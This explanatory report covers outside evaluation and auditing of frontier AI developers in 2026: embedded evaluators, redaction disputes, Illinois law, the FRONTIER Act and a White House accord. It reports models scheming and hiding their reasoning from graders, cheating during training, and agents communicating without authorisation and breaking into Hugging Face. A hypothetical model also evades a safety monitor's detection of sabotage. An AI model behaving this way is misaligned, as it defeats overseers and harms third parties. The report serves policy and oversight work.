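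The proposal is mainly about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Apollo argues that evaluators can still find evidence of scheming unless a model can both choose well when to misbehave and reason without giving observers any useful clue to how it would act elsewhere. Tests before release rely on the finished model lacking at least one of these abilities.

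Training could undermine that assumption. Suppose a developer sees a half-trained model reasoning about how to deceive its graders, adds examples of more honest-sounding reasoning, and continues training. If the developer does this repeatedly, the model may learn to keep its plans but stop writing them down. Each correction might look reasonable, and the final model might pass every test.

Apollo sets out three tiers of access:

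1. **Intermediate models.** Evaluators test versions of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them, or let them ask their own questions through an interface.
2. **Training data.** Assessors examine the examples, practice tasks and scoring systems used in training, and then the records of what the model did. They could learn from these whether it misbehaved in its real training and received rewards for it, which a separate test cannot show.
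3. **The developer's decisions.** Assessors review each significant change to the training run, what staff had noticed beforehand, and how they responded.

In the OpenAI case, the second tier would cover the rise in cheating, and the third would cover the warning signs staff noticed in May and June.

There is some evidence that checkpoints reveal changes in behaviour. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier one. But both this tendency and the cheating in OpenAI's research model increased during training. Neither case shows what Apollo fears most, which is a tendency that appears and then becomes hidden.

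### Secrets and objections

Apollo admits its proposal would expose intellectual property. The first tier alone requires large amounts of raw reasoning, which could help a rival in bulk even if no single passage is very valuable. Apollo suggests keeping the material on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them. The second tier is probably riskier, since a single scoring system or set of practice tasks may be worth stealing on its own.

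Developers could start with less sensitive trials, giving evaluators access to an outdated training run or only to the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Or an evaluator could send its grading instructions to the developer, which would apply them and return the scores. That would protect the data best, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to apply the instructions honestly. Apollo also points out that financial auditors, security firms and chip factories already handle other companies' valuable secrets.

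A developer might answer that it already does this work, as Anthropic did when it reviewed training tasks and monitored training for its Claude Mythos Preview model. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not measured how effective these checks were, and that they had not caught some problematic tasks until after training on them had begun. Apollo adds that safety staff are short of time during development, and that outsiders cannot check the conclusions of an internal review. Apollo has a commercial interest in outside assessments because it intends to carry them out itself.

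Apollo doubts that developers would buy assessments to help with debugging, since their own engineers know the systems better. Jongwon Park objected in a comment on Meinke's post that a single internal team "shares its own blind spots", and compared the assessments to hiring outsiders to test a company's computer security. The Hugging Face case gives Park's objection some support, because OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the problem but did not recognise how serious it was.

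Alex Mallen thought a model was somewhat more likely to start scheming while in use than to learn to do so in training. If so, an assessor could examine every checkpoint and still miss the danger. The July incident fits both possibilities. OpenAI traced the agents' tendency to communicate without authorisation to training, but many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face only after reading messages from other agents.

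## The dispute over embedded evaluators and the right to publish

The three researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and had to let the company cut non-public information from their report. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices with access close to an employee's, and promised them editorial freedom. A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. The evaluators accept that a developer may keep some secrets, so the dispute is mostly about who decides what counts as a secret and how long it stays out of the published report.

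### The September pledges and the forum's letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his offer on 12 September in an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of advanced AI. According to Reuters, he said external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

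Evaluators have good reasons to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that embedding can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

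On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, replied to the pledges with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
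2. Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints. They should be free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak to the board promptly and without a filter. The developer may redact their reports only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
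4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that they can expect to keep after such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant employees. Developers may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

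The third condition meets much of the confidentiality objection, since a developer could still redact a training method. But the letter does not set a time limit or say who would decide whether a commercial interest is "critical", and developers and evaluators are likely to disagree about both. Many of the signatories led organisations that might do the evaluations, so they had an interest in terms that favoured evaluators.

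OpenAI soon added its own condition. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wanted time to fix the problems assessors found before the findings were published. A delay is reasonable for a flaw in a safeguard, which an attacker could exploit as soon as the report came out. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because it would protect only the company.

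### What the companies fear

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies worried embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator who spends months among a developer's researchers will hear which experiments failed and what the researchers plan to try next. Knowing that an expensive idea doesn't work could save a rival months. Embedding makes it easier to protect weights and documents, because they can stay on the company's machines, but harder to protect what the researchers know.

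The evaluators also work for competing companies. Early in 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. If that person were later embedded at OpenAI, the company might reasonably worry about how much they would tell former colleagues.

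The companies also worry about what evaluators publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. If evaluators published even a single figure for how much a new method had improved a model, competitors could infer that the method was worth copying.

Reuters' sources described a fear, not a leak that had already happened, though a developer can hardly wait for a leak before taking precautions.

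### Observers, exclusivity and review before publication

The measures under discussion in October would each have reduced the risk of a leak, but at some cost to the evaluators' independence.

One proposal was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams. An observer could stop an evaluator from examining an unrelated project, but would also learn what the evaluators suspected and could warn the people responsible. Staff would be less likely to criticise a manager's decision with a colleague in the room, which is why the letter asks for candid one-to-one conversations. A developer could reduce these problems by using observers only when evaluators handle its most valuable code, and by keeping interviews private.

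Another proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied only to individuals, an organisation could keep separate teams and lose relatively little. A rule covering whole organisations would prevent METR from comparing the leading developers from the inside, make it dependent on one company for access, and give it more to lose by offending that company. By November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither had completely barred it from working with the other. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

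The third measure, review before publication, is harmless if it only lets the developer correct mistakes. A right to redact is more serious because the developer can remove the evidence for a conclusion it dislikes, and a right to approve lets it block the report. Even if the developer never uses these rights, they may affect what evaluators write, much as the fear of discouraging future hosts affected the Hugging Face reviewers.

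According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cutting material to protect confidential information. Anthropic's practice is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control", unless the promise covered only evaluators the company already trusted.

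Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR therefore seems to have had better terms than a newcomer would get. Companies naturally trust organisations they have worked with before. But if only familiar evaluators can publish freely, new ones will struggle to build a reputation, and the field will stay as small and as close to the developers as its critics say it is.

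### When the evidence is itself the secret

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR ran into this problem within weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The answer matters to every competitor, and it matters for safety because a company whose models do much of its research might develop dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

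METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the fact of the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

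Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain which was right. This made the redactions a greater loss, because readers needed to see the evidence to decide whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. If it had pointed clearly in one direction, they could have relied on METR to report it accurately.

Anthropic was not simply suppressing criticism, since METR (2026) had published a review in May saying that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the review found that a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In its report on the four developers, METR also said that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information had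 been important to its conclusions. The subject probably made the difference in November. A developer can often let an evaluator describe how a model misbehaves without revealing how it built the model, but its rate of research progress is itself close to a trade secret.

### One finding treated three ways

A hypothetical example shows the drawbacks of each way of handling such a secret. Suppose a developer has cut the cost of running its model by 60 per cent by letting the model do part of its reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. The company's safety monitor reads only the words. An embedded evaluator plants 100 attempts at sabotage and finds that the monitor catches 55, compared with 90 for the previous model. The new method caused the drop, and no competitor knows about it.

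Under full publication, the evaluator publishes the detection rates, the method and the saving. Customers can decide whether to trust the model, and other researchers can check the explanation and look for a better monitor. Developers planning something similar learn of the danger. However, rivals also learn that the method works and saves 60 per cent, so some may adopt it before anyone has repaired the monitor. The developer loses an expensive secret and will probably give the next evaluator less access.

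Under redaction with an outside check, the public report gives the two detection rates but not the cause. A referee who works for neither side reads the full version and certifies that the cuts protect a real trade secret and that the conclusion follows from the evidence. Readers learn how serious the problem is, but they can't suggest a fix, and a rival may make the same mistake. They also have to trust the referee. In the 2026 agreements, the evaluator generally tells readers whether the cuts mattered. This is useful but weaker than a referee's check, because the evaluator has just negotiated those cuts with the company. A referee would add more if the developer had to restore any cut the referee thought unjustified.

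In a **confidential report**, the evaluator gives the full finding to the developer's board or to a regulator, but not to the public. This is fast and protects the secret well. The board could stop staff from using the model until the monitor works, but its members may also care about the 60 per cent saving. A regulator has no stake in that saving, and if it receives reports from several developers, it can warn the others without naming the company. But it needs legal power to act, and outsiders will not know whether it has used that power. If the board or the regulator does nothing, the evaluator may be unable to warn anyone else.

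The developer could combine these options. It could publish the detection rates at once, send the full report to its board and a regulator, and release the explanation after, say, a year, when the secret would probably have less commercial value. The letter's demand for time-limited redaction suggests a similar approach. This arrangement seems best for this finding, provided that someone other than the developer can enforce the deadline.

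### The terms at the end of 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe terms that differ from those METR had at Anthropic:

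| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, safety documents and many past transcripts |
| What the company may remove, or ask to remove | Any non-public information, in the November report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
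| What the evaluator may say about the cuts | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in these terms. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could report them to OpenAI but not to the public. The unredacted report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee, which partly meets the letter's condition on access to the board. The announced terms do not include the letter's protection against lawsuits.

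Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish what further access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The refusals will be useful evidence about the confidentiality objection.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something embarrassing. If that happens, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm the information and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

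If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would probably hesitate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

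OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. Mowshowitz agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. He still welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, and he hoped they would lead to something fuller.

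### Criticism of the evaluators

Even under generous terms, the developer would still choose who assesses it. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company can also influence the result earlier by inviting only organisations whose approach it likes. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became an assessor. Goodfire turned the offer down, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so he thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

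Other critics object that the evaluators come from one small circle. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good and has devoted much of both to preventing AI catastrophes. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) lists the usual complaints: these organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of those companies' models, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Some White House officials share these concerns. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and says it takes no funding from the leading developers.

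People in the industry answer that the field has always been small, and that former employees of these companies understand the models best. This is true, but the same ties strengthen the developers' objection about trade secrets. A company might worry about an evaluator who has friends at a rival for the same reason the public worries about one who has friends at the company.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, directs this criticism at the AI Evaluator Forum. A few days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he examined AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations that the forum's letter recommends. He found that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in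 an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation organisation, and takes funding from their father's charity, which also has links to the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

The forum could close most of these gaps with waiting periods and wider disclosure rules. The evaluator's hope of being invited back is a harder problem, because declaring interests cannot remove it as long as the developer controls access. Bak-Coleman makes a good case that the incentives are poor, but poor incentives alone do not prove that an evaluator has changed a finding. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is some evidence to the contrary, since Anthropic invited it back.

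Anthropic has also looked for evaluators outside this circle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Few people would associate Accenture with the effective altruism movement, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want the models to look safe.

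The most radical critics think embedded evaluation does harm even when the evaluators are honest. Some campaigners who want to ban the development of superintelligence argue that companies should have to prove their work is safe before continuing, but embedded evaluation lets them continue until an outsider proves a danger. In their view, evaluators lend credibility to work that nobody has shown to be safe, and may keep quiet about their worst fears to preserve their access.

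This is a fair objection to any company that presents an evaluator's visit as approval. But a government that wanted to make developers prove their models safe would still need people able to check the proof. The forum describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight, not a replacement for it. According to NPR, METR's November report, despite its redactions, raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build its own successors, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

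## Audits required by Illinois law and promised in the White House accord

Embedded evaluators work at a developer's invitation, so a developer that dislikes their terms can decline to invite them. Two American measures from 2026 are meant to make outside audits routine. An Illinois law enacted in July will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In an accord signed at the White House in September, six companies promised outside audits of their own. Illinois can enforce its requirement, but its auditors mainly check whether a company follows a plan that the company wrote. The accord's auditors are supposed to check whether the company's controls work, which is more useful to know, but no law requires these audits and nobody can compel a company to allow them.

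### Who must have an audit in Illinois

The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's record, *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

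The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to be audited if it has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The revenue threshold exempts a company that spends billions on training but has little revenue.

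The first test will probably miss more models over time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed about every eight months, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations when Pritzker signed the law would take only about a fifth as many by January 2028 (18 months is 2.25 halvings, and 0.5^2.25 ≈ 0.21), and so would fall outside the law.

Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to write a safety plan and to be audited both start on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that auditors therefore have about a year and a half to build up their expertise. Because the two duties start together, the first auditors may have only a few months of developers' practice under their plans to examine. The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor and to publish the audit report within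 30 days of receiving it, but sets no date for finishing the audit. If a developer hired its first auditor in December 2028, the report might not be public until well into 2029.

### Auditing a plan and assessing a model

The safety plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, deals with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

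The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of its weights and the risks of using models internally. The Act doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

Suppose a developer writes in its plan that it will run a certain cyberattack benchmark on every new model and add safeguards if the score is above 90. Its next model scores 85, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor reruns the benchmark, gets 85 again, checks that the right manager approved the release, and finds full compliance. But if a model that scores 70 can break into a hospital's network, the threshold is too high, and the auditor has no duty to say so. An evaluator who tested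 what the model could do, rather than whether the developer followed its plan, would be much more likely to discover the danger.

Such a law also gives companies a reason to promise little in their plans, since a developer with a strict plan can be penalised for missing a step. Publishing the plans offers some protection against this, because anyone can compare one company's plan with another's.

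However, the audit covers the whole section of the Act in which the plan appears, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company has announced that its model can't help a novice build a weapon, an auditor who takes the section seriously would have to look at the company's test results. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to run new tests, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith doesn't break the rule.

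Outside evaluation of the model is close to optional, since a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The plan must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks, and the report published with each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

### What the auditor sees and what the state sees

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Illinois lawmakers therefore treated the confidentiality objection as a reason to control how auditors work, but not to withhold relevant material from them.

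The limit on note-taking could do real harm. US auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years so that an inspector can check how they reached their opinion. An AI auditor that could take nothing away would have little to show an inspector, or to defend itself with if the company disputed a finding.

The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. It keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

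Illinois officials are entitled only to the redacted report. The developer sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency agency, and the same redactions apply if they ask for access to the report. The Act exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that the state might sometimes obtain one, but no clause obliges the developer to hand it over. An official who suspects that a company has blacked out an embarrassing finding and called it a trade secret would probably have to go to court to find out. In Europe, the AI Office normally receives developers' reports unredacted.

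Only the Illinois attorney general can sue. A company that fails to have an audit, or breaks its own plan, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, and for the biggest developers it is trivial. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of a year's sales. In Illinois, the embarrassment of a public lawsuit is more likely to deter companies than the penalty.

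### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

Illinois passed an audit requirement after two larger states had given up on one. California's legislature passed an annual audit duty in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. An early version of its successor, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act also required them. Legislators removed both clauses before the bills passed, although MultiState notes that advocates had pushed for them. Both bills became narrower in the face of industry opposition, so dropping the audits was probably one of the concessions needed to pass them.

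### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would replace the Illinois audit with something stronger for the biggest companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, has two levels of outside scrutiny:

- **Large developers** would need an annual audit of compliance with their own plans. The drafters took most of this clause almost word for word from Illinois, but left out the check on false statements. A company is large if, over three years, it has revenue of more than $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development.
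- **Very large developers**, with revenue of more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate.

In the invented case above, the organisation would have to ask whether 90 was a sensible threshold. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organisations, write minimum requirements for companies' plans, and receive the organisations' reports. A typical assessment would go as follows:

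1. At least every six months, the organisation sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations.
3. The organisation has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted version.
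5. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction is too broad, the under secretary reviews it and rules within 30 days.

The last step provides a referee, which the embedded evaluators' 2026 agreements lacked. The developer may still impose confidentiality rules on the organisation, but they must be "narrowly tailored", and the report must describe any material limit on access. The drafters were less careful about the ordinary compliance audit. One clause gives officials access only to a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

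The organisation would find it very hard to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. If a model would bring benefits of $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the two balance when the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. One careful expert might put the chance at 0.1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, which means an expected loss of $1 billion or $50 billion. They would reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and current tests of AI models can't show which is right.

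The bill also gives assessors conflicting incentives. An organisation loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. But nobody can sue it over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Perhaps no organisation would accept the work without that immunity, since a single claim could bankrupt it, but the immunity leaves the fear of losing a licence as the main incentive to be careful.

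If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the organisation would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Ordinary violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a company that refused access for 30 days could owe $30 million.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans, said the incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Obernolte, the lead sponsor, stressed clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI.

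Much of the opposition has been to the Great American AI Act, the longer draft the bill came from. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, says the bill improved after advice from researchers and civil society groups, so these critics may not all oppose the new version.

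They may still dislike that the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the targets. Illinois residents would gain a deeper assessment of the biggest developers, but for developers that are only large, the bill would replace the state's compliance audit with a slightly narrower one.

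None of this is likely to happen soon. The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action by September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, another Democratic sponsor, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on keeping models contained. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

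### Four promises at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

1. Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
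2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Large banks have a similar structure, and it would address the failures of 2026 fairly well. OpenAI's managers missed the significance of warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and an internal team that reported to the board might have done better. The Illinois auditor would have dealt with that failure only if OpenAI's published plan had covered it.

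The accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

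The accord's published commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit and do not define "independent". They also allow an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, so Anthropic could perhaps name METR, and OpenAI could name one of the four organisations it already hosts, without changing their current practices.

| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
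| Main question | Did the company follow its own plan and publish what it should? | Are the plan and safeguards adequate? | Do the company's controls work? |
| Who may audit | Anyone competent, with no financial interest in the company | Organisations with a federal licence | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | The same, plus staff and systems | Not specified |
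| Who gets the full report | The developer | The developer and the government | The board committee |
| If the company refuses | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million a day | No legal penalty |

The confidentiality objection hardly applies to the accord, because each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on access and publication. This may be one reason companies that had resisted compulsory outside assessment in Europe were willing to sign.

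The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If these talks lead to a permanent standards body, auditors could use its standards instead of devising new ones for every company. Developers would have to take part, because they know most about which controls are practical, but they would then be helping to set the standards for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a different kind of body, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval.

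### How much assurance an audit gives

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), are meant to show readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; suggested as a starting point for frontier AI generally |
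| AAL-2 | Risks across the whole company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | Suggested near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The Illinois audit has some features of the second level. The auditor looks at the whole organisation, reads unredacted documents and assesses internal controls. But the Act gives the auditor a right of access to "materials" and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, does not mention interviews or direct use of the company's systems. An audit based only on documents the company supplied would be closer to the first level. The auditor would also need to judge the company against good industry practice, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, not only against its own plan.

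An audit under the accord could reach the first or second level, or fall short of both. An auditor with several months, full access and freedom to test the controls might reach the second. Another might interview the internal team for two days and read its slides. Both audits would apparently satisfy the third commitment, so how thorough an audit is will depend more on the contract than on the accord.

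A high level of assurance also does not guarantee safety. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, and an auditor could be very confident that a company had followed a poor plan.

Annual audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, with automated monitoring of fast-moving ones. The FRONTIER Act would partly address the problem by requiring assessors to report within seven days that new information had overturned an earlier finding. Illinois requires developers to report serious incidents between audits and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require auditors to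 update their findings.

### Who chooses and who pays

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not specify whether free computing credits or free use of a model count as such an interest, although several of the best-known evaluators accept one or the other. It also sets no waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor, and nothing stops a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would decide which auditors were qualified, but the developer would still choose among them.

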